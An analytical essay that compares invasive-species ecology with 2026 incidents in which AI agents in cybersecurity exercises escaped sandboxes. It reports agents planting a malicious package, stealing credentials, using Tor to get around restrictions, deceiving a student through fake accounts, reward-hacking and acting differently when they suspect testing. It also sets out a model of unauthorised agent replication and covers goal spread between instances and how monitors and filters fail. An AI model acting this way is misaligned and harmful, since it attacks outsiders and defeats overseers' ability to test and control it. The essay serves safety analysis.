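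Carthey and colleagues cite an estimate that introduced predators have about twice as much impact on native prey as native predators do. It is less clear that naivety explains the difference. In *Eco-evolutionary experience and behavioral innovation in interactions with non-native species*, Ruland, Meltl and colleagues (2024) examined 86 records of native birds, mammals and amphibians that had changed their behaviour after a newcomer arrived. They classified each newcomer by how much it resembled species that the native had evolved with. They had population trends for 61 of the records.

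| How the newcomer compared with familiar species | Records in which the native population declined |
|---|---|
| It belonged to an entirely new guild (a group of species that live in a similar way) | All four |
| It had a new trait that affected the native | 29% |
| It had no such trait | 24% |

The first row fits the naivety hypothesis but is based on only four records, and the difference between the other two rows was not statistically significant. The comparison also mixed predators with newcomers that natives could eat. None of the edible newcomers belonged to a new guild, so part of the pattern may arise because gaining food is better than gaining a predator. When Ruland and colleagues looked at predators alone, familiarity had no significant effect. Their records also excluded natives that did not react at all, which should suffer most if the hypothesis is right. The researchers describe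 the work as a proof of concept.

Testing native animals before a newcomer arrives avoids some of these problems. In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, Gérard, Jourdan and colleagues (2016) tested lizards from New Caledonia, an island territory that cane toads and mongooses had not yet colonised. They put each lizard in a box with two tiles to hide under, only one of which had scented paper beneath it. Skinks avoided the smell of cats, which had lived on the islands since the nineteenth century, and of cane toads, which the skinks had never met. They did not clearly avoid the smell of mongooses. Geckos avoided none of the smells, not even that of cats.

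Experience alone does not explain why the skinks reacted to toads or why the geckos were indifferent to cats. The toad scent included poison squeezed from the toads' glands, so the skinks may have just disliked an irritant. And in the Australian feeding trials, about 40% of monitors with no experience of toads refused the toad leg. Naivety is therefore a matter of degree, and knowing that a species has never met a newcomer is not enough to predict how it will react.

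### Restraints missing from the AI exercises

The 2026 cybersecurity exercises also lacked some of the usual restraints on the agents. The table compares the British exercise with the four in which Claude models reached real systems by mistake.

| Restraint | Exercises run for Anthropic | UK AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Intended, but a configuration error left a connection open | Not intended |
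| Filters against cyberattacks | Switched off for testing | Switched off for testing |
| Live monitoring of the agent | Absent | Absent, although general security monitoring covered the network |
| Instructions about which systems to leave alone | Absent | No instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| The model's own safety training | Present | Present |

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, only the models' own training remained.

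The missing filters resemble a plant's missing pathogens, because the generally released versions of Claude normally run with them. But a plant loses its pathogens by accident, whereas the testers removed the filters on purpose and could not easily have kept them. Anthropic later ran its released models' filters over the records of the three incidents it studied closely, and found that they would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a cyberattack. This would have prevented the harm, but only by ending each exercise soon after it started.

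The company also tested a safeguard from Claude Code, its programming tool. The safeguard checks each action before it happens, and would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, whose run looked unusually like a normal exercise. In a few re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route and was blocked again. How well a safeguard works therefore depends partly on the agent, just as a pathogen's effect depends on the plant.

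After the incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It can block an action, end the task and alert a person. It reliably caught the behaviour in the old records, but this was an easy test because its designers already knew what had gone wrong.

The British institute caught its agents while they were still running, but partly by luck. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. One agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 28 July this traffic set off a general security alarm, and staff stopped every run within an hour. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

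Even the wording of a prompt can determine whether an agent is restrained. "You do not have internet access" only describes the environment, so it no longer keeps the agent offline if someone has left a connection open. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply in that case. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions.

### How the recipients fared

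The malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI is the clearest case for comparing recipients, because they all received it from the same source within the same hour. PyPI's defences had slowed the agent, and PyPI's automated security systems later removed the package. By then, the agent had obtained credentials from one of the 15 outside systems that installed it.

That system was a security company's scanner, and Anthropic believes that it treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner meets dangerous things unusually often because of where it looks, just as a yellow-spotted monitor does when it hunts beside a shrinking pool. It can safely install dangerous packages only where there is nothing worth stealing. The other 14 systems apparently did the same kind of work without exposing credentials that the agent could use, so the difference lay in how their owners had set them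 up. But if Anthropic is right that all 15 belonged to security companies, one failure in 15 is weak evidence of how ordinary computers would have fared.

Anthropic's first search found attacks on three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of them in late July, and neither had detected the activity. In one case, agents had obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database. They had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and reading credentials from a debugging page that anyone could open. Security specialists have known how to defend against these methods for years, but these organisations had not done so. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped by exploiting flaws that nobody had previously reported. The software's owner could not have fixed those flaws in advance, so its position was more like that of a grass exposed to a root chemical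 it had never encountered.

The attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project failed because people examined the code. UK AISI credited human review in its first account, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that the first person to raise the alarm was a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. He noticed that the proposed change contained a program for installing malware and warned the developer. The agent had targeted the project because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the simulated network.

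The agent argued with Demir through two of its fake accounts. He did not realise he was dealing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, with Claude helping him evaluate it. The developer then confirmed that the code was malicious and rejected the change.

Demir didn't need to know what kind of attacker he faced, because the attack was familiar and a familiar check exposed it. Similarly, ecologists say that prey may be able to cope with a new predator if their existing defences work against it. The less familiar pressure from invented people nearly worked.

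Vigilance like Demir's also has a drawback, because open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers, and a developer who treated them all as attackers would lose most of that help. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier.

### Dividing the harm between agent and surroundings

Accounts of the incidents differ in emphasis. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's incident more a containment story than an attacker story, and thought the same lessons applied to the Claude incidents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), emphasises that the models broke through their boundaries and took actions that nobody had specifically authorised. That describes OpenAI's agents well but fits the other cases less well,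 because those agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. UK AISI blames both the agent's persistence and the conditions of its test, and Anthropic moved towards a similar division of blame over the summer.

None of these accounts gives a percentage for each cause, and such a figure would be hard to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scarce prey alone would reduce a lizard population by 10%, toads alone by 30%, and the two together by 90%. The separate effects add up to 40 percentage points. The other 50 occur only when both causes are present, so there is no natural way to divide them. Nearly all the harm in the Claude incidents was of this joint kind, because it required both an open connection and an agent willing to misuse it.

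Changing either the agent or the recipient, while the rest of the situation stays the same, makes a large difference to the outcome. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages. Among the recipients, only one of the 15 systems that installed the package leaked credentials.

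These comparisons concern causes and do not settle who was to blame. A stronger password might have stopped Opus 4.7, but the company it attacked had never agreed to be tested. The testers could have closed the connection, and Anthropic could have trained a more cautious model. The attacked company could only have prepared for attackers in general, because it could not have known that someone had given its name to a fictional target.

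## Spread and change after arrival

The cane toad has changed since it reached Queensland in 1935, and so have the animals that meet it. What happens when a species first arrives may therefore be a poor guide to what happens fifty years later.

### Toads that travel faster

The north-western edge of the toads' Australian range at first advanced by less than 15 kilometres a year, and later by more than 50. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that had tracked 650 toads by radio in Australia, Hawaii and French Guiana, where the species is native. As toads spread across tropical Australia, the distance each moved in a day rose from about 20 metres to 200. They seem to have first stopped returning to the same daytime shelter, and later begun to travel further each night.

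This is not just a response to the landscape, because toads bred in the laboratory inherit their parents' rate of travel. The main explanation is *spatial sorting*. Suppose people release toads along a line. After a season, the fastest are furthest ahead. They breed with one another because no slower toads have got that far, and their young are faster than average. The fastest of those young form the next front. *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* points out that this happens whether or not the genes for fast travel help a toad survive or reproduce.

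Fast travel appears to have drawbacks for the toads. In *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) scanned the skeletons of 55 toads. Relative to body size, toads from the newly invaded west had upper arm bones 9.2% longer and shin bones 12.5% shorter than toads from Queensland. These proportions probably suit them to long series of quick, short hops. Toads at the front also often have spinal arthritis. *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads* reports that these toads put less energy into immune defence and reproduction. The finding on reproduction is surprising because a front with few competitors should favour toads that breed quickly.

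*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) measured the effect of spatial sorting by suppressing it in some laboratory populations of bean beetles, something field studies cannot do. After ten generations, populations with sorting had spread 8.9% further than those without it. Their spread was also 41 times as variable, which makes such invasions harder to forecast. The gain in distance is modest compared with the toads' several-fold acceleration, but the toads had about 50 generations in their first 70 years, according to *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal behaviour* (2009).

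The spread of cane toads did not speed up everywhere. In Hawaii, the toads have little vacant habitat to move into, and dry ground makes long journeys risky. On Australia's east coast, where cold nights hold them back, the southern front has moved less than 10 kilometres a year. Shine and colleagues conclude that the acceleration depended on a vast, continuous stretch of suitable habitat.

### Tadpoles that hunt hatchlings

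A female toad can lay more than 10,000 eggs in a small pond, so Australian tadpoles compete mainly with other toads. *The evolution of targeted cannibalism and cannibal-induced defenses in invasive populations* (DeVore, Crossland and colleagues, 2021) found that these tadpoles have evolved to eat toad hatchlings. Live Science's *Cannibal toads eat so many of their young, they're speeding up evolution* describes the experiments. In more than 500 trials, the researchers put one tadpole in a container with ten hatchlings. The odds that a hatchling would be eaten were about 2.6 times as high with an Australian tadpole as with one from the native range. The researchers also offered tadpoles two traps, one holding hatchlings and one empty. The odds of an Australian tadpole entering the trap with hatchlings were about 30 times the odds of it entering the empty one. Native-range tadpoles had no preference.

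The hatchlings have changed too. Tadpoles cannot eat other tadpoles, so a hatchling is safe from cannibalism once it becomes a tadpole. Australian hatchlings become tadpoles in about four days instead of five, and they tend to speed up further when they detect a cannibal nearby. Those that speed up develop more slowly afterwards, which would explain why the response is weaker in the native range, where tadpoles do not seek out hatchlings.

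The tadpoles find hatchlings by the poison that the mother puts in her eggs as a defence against other species. *Choosy cannibals* (Crossland, Shine and DeVore, 2022) reports that tadpoles can remove over 99% of the toad eggs in a natural pond but usually ignore the eggs of native frogs. When the researchers added toad poison to the water, the tadpoles ate more of the frog eggs. No native Australian animal makes this poison, so in Australia it is a reliable sign of young toads.

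A later study, which Byford describes in *Cane toads are not consistent cannibals*, found that larger tadpoles are more cannibalistic in the toads' native French Guiana as well as in Australia, although Australian tadpoles eat more at any given size. Not every invading toad evolves to be more cannibalistic. *A biological invasion reduces rates of cannibalism by Japanese toad tadpoles* reports the opposite change in a Japanese toad. DeVore told Live Science that cannibalism may limit the number of cane toads but is unlikely to wipe them out.

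### Predators that adjust

Some Australian predators have also adjusted to the toads. Aiyer, Shine and colleagues (2022) hung chicken necks and the hind halves of toads, with the poison glands removed, beside pools where freshwater crocodiles live (*Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*). Crocodiles took 290 chicken baits and 262 toad baits where toads had not arrived, but 19 chicken baits and only 5 toad baits where toads had been present for about eight years.

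The crocodiles also changed where they fed. Where there were no toads, they took 39% of their baits from over the water and the rest from the bank or the water's edge. Where toads were present, they took 83% from over the water, where a crocodile can quickly rinse its mouth. Both findings rest on only 24 baits taken where toads were present, all in one area. Learning is the more likely cause of the aversion, because newly hatched crocodiles from different places were equally willing to eat toads.

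Red-bellied black snakes seem to have evolved as well. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that, after toads arrived, the snakes became less likely to try to eat toads, less affected by their poison and less able to swallow a toad large enough to kill them. Learning could explain the first change but is unlikely to explain the other two.

A difference between wild populations does not by itself show that they have evolved. Gardner, Kepas and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in morphology and in composition and release of parotoid gland secretion*, caught cane toads across Florida, where they are also an introduced species. The odds that a captured toad would release poison nearly doubled with each degree of latitude northward. But after three weeks in a laboratory, northern and southern toads responded alike to the same dose of adrenaline. The difference in the field may therefore come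 from how much adrenaline the toads release when disturbed. Similarly, two AI agents running copies of the same model can behave differently when they have read different things.

### What could play these parts for AI agents

For an invasion to change as it spreads, its population must grow, its members must differ, and those differences must be able to persist. Among AI agents, each of these conditions could come from a different process.

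Copying a model increases the number of agents without adding variety, since every copy has the same *weights*, the values that training adjusts. Crawley and Tanaka describe several ways agents might multiply without permission. An agent could steal the keys that let a program use a commercial model, install a publicly available model on hijacked computers, copy its own weights to an outside server, or recruit other agents that are already running.

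Shared files and messages can create differences between agents and pass them on. An agent that reads another's notes may adopt its methods without any change to its weights, much as an animal picks up a habit. OpenAI's agents adopted one another's methods this way on their unauthorised message board. Something like spatial sorting could also occur, because only agents that get past a barrier can leave notes on the far side. Later arrivals will therefore read advice from agents that were able and willing to cross. This would happen even if nobody rewarded crossing, though apparently no one has tested it.

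Retraining can make an agent's habit permanent and put it into every new copy, as when one of OpenAI's training runs rewarded an agent for breaking into its own testing interface. The organisations affected can adapt too. A security team can publish a fix that thousands of others install the same day, whereas each crocodile has to eat a harmful species to learn to avoid it.

### When a larger group grows and a smaller one dies out

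Crawley and Tanaka's model, from October 2026, covers only the first of these processes, the growth in numbers. It describes a population of N active AI systems, each able to help add more. During each interval, which lasts τ on average, the population loses a fraction μ of these systems, for example because someone shuts them down or their access expires.

Suppose that the agents work alone. Each makes one attempt per interval to add agents, the attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Together they add κqN agents and lose μN, so the population changes at the rate

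τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows if q > μ/κ. This condition does not depend on the population's size, so a population of ten agents grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand. Without collaboration, growth depends on how capable each agent is.

If the agents collaborate, they make a single joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κ agents for every existing member:

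τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).

Growth now requires p(N) > μ/κ. If larger groups succeed more often, a group can meet this condition by getting bigger, without any member becoming more capable. This produces the strong Allee effect, in which a population below a critical size shrinks and one above it grows. Ecologists named the effect after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

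To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work required, but it solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. This gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

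N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The threshold group size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table adds invented values of κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, which give the required 20%.

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average number added | Average number lost |
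|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 111 | 100 |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would find that they could not sustain themselves, but it would be wrong to conclude that 1,000 could not either.

A population above the threshold can still shrink, because the equation describes average growth. In any one interval, the 1,000 agents either succeed and gain a net 400, or fail and lose 100. They have about a 15% chance of failing eight times in a row, which would take them back below the threshold.

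The model also relies on several assumptions:

- The mix of agents and the defences they face stay the same as the population grows.
- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents, or at least as some power of it.
- Computers and stolen credentials never run short, so each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population.
- A large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one, although it might be easier to detect.
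- A success adds more agents than the population loses in an interval (κ > μ). Otherwise no population can grow.

Relaxing the assumption about useful work can change the result substantially. If a shared communication channel limits how much the agents can do together, the threshold rises to about 550 agents in one example. Under the same limit, if collaboration helps too little, there is no threshold and every population declines. If crowding makes large groups less effective, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

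This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka chose its numbers for illustration instead of fitting them to data on agents that add agents. They also compared its curve with OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, including a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. With only three points for each setting, many other curves would fit as well. The estimates of β from the security test ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. If the model's other numbers stay the same, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents.

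The model therefore does not show that any real population is near a threshold, but it is a reason not to assume that a large group is safe because a small one was. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on security tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

### Goals that spread between agents

A population of agents can also become more dangerous without growing if a bad goal spreads among its existing members. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread is the most likely near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims.

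In this argument, a model has mostly good motives, but in some rare situation one instance (a single running copy) adopts an ambitious long-term goal. It then has a reason to spread the goal to other instances, so that they work towards it too. An agent that only wants to finish its present task has much less reason to do this. The goal could spread through shared code that other instances read and imitate, or through posts on the internet. In the most serious version, an instance runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company and alters the instructions, memory files or servers that other instances use.

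Tests before release could easily miss the first step. If a situation that triggers the goal comes up once in 100,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests, but would appear about ten times in a million real tasks. Some triggers may never occur in tests, because an agent may consider ambitious plans only when it has real resources.

The main evidence is that Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research treats this as a character trait that spread through public posts. But many instances of Grok could have behaved alike because they had the same instructions or were answering similar users, and Redwood Research does not distinguish these causes from instances copying one another. An offensive persona is also very different from a secret long-term plan. Redwood Research considers spread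 of that more serious kind quite unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expects these limits to weaken.

OpenAI's incident is better evidence that agents can influence one another on a large scale. But the agents mostly picked up methods from one another on the message board. They already had the same kind of task and were looking for the same kind of answer, and some refused to join in. The incident does not show agents adopting a new goal from another agent.

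A habit that spreads between agents through shared text may be easier to undo than an evolved change in a species. If the habit exists only in a memory file, deleting the file should remove it from instances that start afterwards. Deleting the file is not enough if retraining has built the habit into the weights or if an agent has hidden copies of the text elsewhere.

### Developers are not natural selection

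The main objection to all these comparisons is that people make AI systems on purpose. Developers choose the training data, test and inspect the model, and can correct it or withdraw every copy they run. Natural selection involves none of these steps. Nobody checked the toads' genes before they spread west, and nobody can correct the genes of the toads already there.

Hendrycks accepts that humans build AI systems but doubts that their intentions will determine which systems succeed. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a competitor's agent that must never break it. If the first agent earns more, other companies will copy it. Companies may also drop human checks after the checks find nothing wrong for months. On this view, one careful developer is not enough, because less careful ones can take its customers. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could eventually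 take minutes, whereas the toads took decades to go through 50 generations.

This is a forecast based on a hypothetical story, and competition can also have the opposite effect, since customers have reason to avoid an agent that might get them sued. But the pressure exists, as Anthropic showed when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one that did slightly better on alignment tests. Selective breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, because a breeder chooses animals for traits that are easy to see, and less visible traits come with them.

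The same case also supports the objection. Anthropic later returned to an earlier checkpoint, trained it differently and got a model with less biased reasoning. Biologists cannot undo the 1935 release of the toads in this way.

Such corrections depend on someone noticing the fault. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Withdrawing a model also does not remove what its agents have already put into other people's systems, such as notes, malicious packages or new accounts. Central control can also let a faulty update reach every copy at once, whereas a harmful mutation in a toad begins in one animal.

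Control is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. People can then keep copies on their own computers, where the developer cannot delete or correct them, and can retrain them to remove safeguards. Agents could also install a published model on hijacked machines without first stealing its weights. A published model still does not spread by itself. Somebody has to run it on expensive hardware, which a government or a hosting company may be able to cut off. But because the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, the objection applies much more strongly to models that run only on their developers' servers.

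## What tests before release can predict

Nobody can take back the cane toad or every copy of a published model, so the best time to find dangers is before release. Biologists test insects before releasing them to control weeds, and AI developers test models before selling access to them. The value of a clean result depends partly on how common harm is to begin with.

### How often introductions do harm

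In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published a global assessment of invasive species. It counted more than 37,000 species that people had established outside their native ranges, and found evidence that more than 3,500 of them, roughly one in ten, cause harm. The share ranged from 6% for plants to 22% for invertebrates.

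These figures leave out species that arrived and died out. An older rule of thumb, the *tens rule*, was meant to include them. The ecologist Mark Williamson proposed in the 1990s that about 10% of imported species get into the wild, 10% of those establish themselves, and 10% of those become pests. Under that rule, 1,000 imported species would produce about one pest.

The rule is inaccurate for some groups. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. At those rates, about 25 of every 100 introduced species would spread, compared with one if the rate at each step were 10%.

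A species can spread without doing harm, and harm is hard to measure. Haubrock and colleagues point out that effects can take a long time to appear and that people disagree about which ones are significant. If an introduced species eats some native animals without reducing their population, one assessor may record an impact and another may not. Harmful species that nobody has studied are also missing from the count, so the IPBES share is probably too low.

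Famous cases lead readers to overestimate how often introductions go wrong, because people write more about the ones that do. Only four of the 512 organisms released to control weeds are known to have reduced populations of other plants. If writers described each of those four 100 times and each of the other 508 once, 44% of the accounts would be about the four, which make up less than 1% of the organisms.

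It would be the same mistake to give a single rate for the AI incidents. Anthropic's first search found that a model attacked real systems in six of about 141,000 runs in which it could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The first rate covers many models and exercises, most of which probably gave the agent no reason to leave its target, so neither rate is much use for predicting the other.

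### Testing an insect on plants

Researchers cannot test an insect on every plant species in a country. They usually choose test plants by how closely they are related to the weed, because most specialised insects eat plants that are related to one another. In a *no-choice* test, they confine the insect with one plant species and check whether it feeds and whether its young develop. In a *choice* test, they also offer the weed.

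Relatedness is generally a reliable guide, but it has exceptions. One involves a weevil that biologists considered releasing against hoary cress, a European plant that is invasive in North America and Australia. In no-choice tests, the weevil's young developed to some extent on desert prince's plume, a distant relative of hoary cress, but not on another species of prince's plume or on a native American pepperweed in the same genus as hoary cress.

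In *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores*, Rapo, Schaffner and colleagues (2019) starved female weevils for a day, caged each one on a leaf from one of 13 plant species, and counted the feeding holes after 48 hours. Feeding followed the plants' mix of glucosinolates, the chemicals that make mustard sharp, more closely than it followed their relatedness to hoary cress. Neither measure predicted feeding by the diamondback moth, which eats many plants in the cabbage family. A list of test plants based only on relatedness can therefore miss a plant that shares the trait the insect responds to.

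Laboratory tests more often err by making an insect look too dangerous. A starved weevil caged on a leaf may eat a plant that it would never find or choose outdoors. In *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants*, Park, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether a weevil that was a candidate for use against houndstongue would find five rare American relatives they worried it might attack. US agencies restrict collecting such plants, which can also be hard to grow, so the researchers used cut flowering stems and scent samples.

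Park and colleagues put each weevil at the base of a forked glass tube, with cues from houndstongue in one arm and from a rare plant in the other. When the weevils could use both sight and smell, only one chose a rare plant. When the other arm held only clean air, the weevils avoided the rare plants. The researchers concluded that attacks in the wild were extremely unlikely.

The avoidance is good evidence, but each test used only 20 weevils for four of the plants and 10 for the fifth. Even if 14% of all weevils would choose a rare plant, all 20 weevils in a test would still avoid it about one time in 20. Each weevil also had only five minutes to choose, whereas a released population would have many seasons.

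### The record after release

Suckling and Sforza found no record of 91.6% of the 512 organisms attacking plants other than their targets. Another 39 fed on other plants without reducing those plants' populations. The remaining four, or 0.8%, were the harmful ones. Suckling and Sforza also cite an earlier review that listed 12 agents attacking plants other than their targets. Biologists had not anticipated six of those cases.

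Park and colleagues accept that recent reviews put population-level harm below 1%, but they also cite a review's argument that further attacks may go undetected or unreported. Suckling and Sforza reply in effect that people might overlook a few chewed leaves but would probably notice a shrinking population. If the true rate were 10%, biologists would have missed about 47 harmful agents, which seems unlikely for common plants. The decline of a rare plant that nobody counted before the release is easier to miss, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 0.8% but still low.

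A low rate does not show how well the tests work, because nobody releases the insects that fail them. Some of the rejected insects might have done no harm outdoors, and some early releases that turned out well had little testing. The rate also counts every harmful agent equally, although one of the four, a thistle weevil, accounted for about half of the attacks on other plants that biologists had recorded up to 2000.

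### The weevil that passed

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a European weevil whose larvae eat the developing seeds of thistles. In 1969 American officials released it to control musk thistle, a weed of grazing land. Host-range tests had correctly predicted that it would be safe for crops. The tests had also shown that the weevil preferred musk thistle and its close relatives but could develop on some thistles of the genus *Cirsium*, which has many species native to North America.

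The officials therefore relied on two further judgements when they concluded that the weevil was safe to release. They judged that an insect with a strong preference for musk thistle would do little damage to other thistles. They also judged that native thistles mattered much less than crops and pasture, a view that Suckling and Sforza attribute to the people who made these decisions in the 1960s.

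Louda, Kendall and colleagues (1997) described the outcome in *Ecological Effects of an Insect Introduced for the Biological Control of Weeds*. Between 1992 and 1996, the weevil damaged a growing share of the flower heads on native thistles, eventually 16% to 77% of the heads on a plant. The damaged heads produced fewer seeds. Native flies that also live in thistle heads were scarcer where the weevil was common.

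A plant population can lose seeds without shrinking, because many of those seeds would never have found room to grow. But Suckling and Sforza report local declines in one native species, the Platte thistle, and expect the weevil to attack about 28 native species to some extent. They class the harm as predictable. They also say that all serious harm from weed control fell on plants in the target's own genus, but musk thistle belongs to a different genus from the Platte thistle, *Carduus*, so this case shows that the danger can extend slightly beyond the target's genus.

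The feeding trials correctly showed what the weevil could eat. They could not show how often it would eat native thistles where musk thistle was scarce, or whether losing those seeds would reduce the native thistles' numbers. No trial could have predicted that later generations would mind harm to native thistles.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of a real system and had no permitted solution.

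Anthropic had left the relevant situation off its list, whereas the thistle weevil's trials had revealed the relevant ability and people discounted it. Yet the incidents all happened in exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Those exercises measured how well a model could hack, and until July nobody had searched the records for attacks on outsiders.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, with another model playing the outside world. In the security exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted the runs in which the agent committed at least one severely harmful act, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. The other scenario in the table gave the agent ordinary software and data work that it could not finish without breaking out of its sandbox.

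| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar results in the earlier assessment but very different results in the security exercise. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to mean anything in 150 runs. The models also rank differently in the two scenarios. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. A single score for "alignment" would hide these differences, just as a list of the plants an insect can eat doesn't show how much of each it eats.

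A third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. That result supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarded cheating contributed to the real attack, and shows that the scenario can detect a model inclined to behave this way.

In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 considered the whole environment fake in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The model was right this time, because the scenario was a simulation and another model had written the human messages. Anthropic therefore cannot tell how much of the remaining 30% or so for its newer models comes from biased reasoning and how much comes from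 correctly recognizing an unconvincing test.

A model can also pass a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in these simulations, but Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was less inclined to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. But according to cheema's summary of Anthropic's investigations, the model was also more aware of being tested than its recent predecessors.

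### When the model suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes a test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not necessarily mean that the model behaved differently, just as a person can wonder whether a caller is a researcher and still answer honestly.

There is some evidence that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that Anthropic sells with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only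 from 57% to 53%.

The experiment covers one added line in one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer. So it may have learned to avoid the kind of opportunity to cheat that testers plant, but still take some that arise by accident.

Anthropic has looked inside its models to see whether awareness of a test affects their behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

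A model that thinks its situation is simulated may behave better or worse than usual. It may behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, and worse if it thinks it is in a hacking game with no real victims, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's security exercise. A tester who sees the word "simulated" in a model's reasoning therefore can't tell from that word alone which way to adjust the score.

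Some invented numbers show how far a score could be off. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, testers will see misbehaviour in

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

of them. Another model that misbehaves 3.1% of the time whatever it suspects would get the same score. Now suppose that real work arouses suspicion in only 10% of cases. The first model's rate rises to about 27%, and the second's stays at 3.1%.

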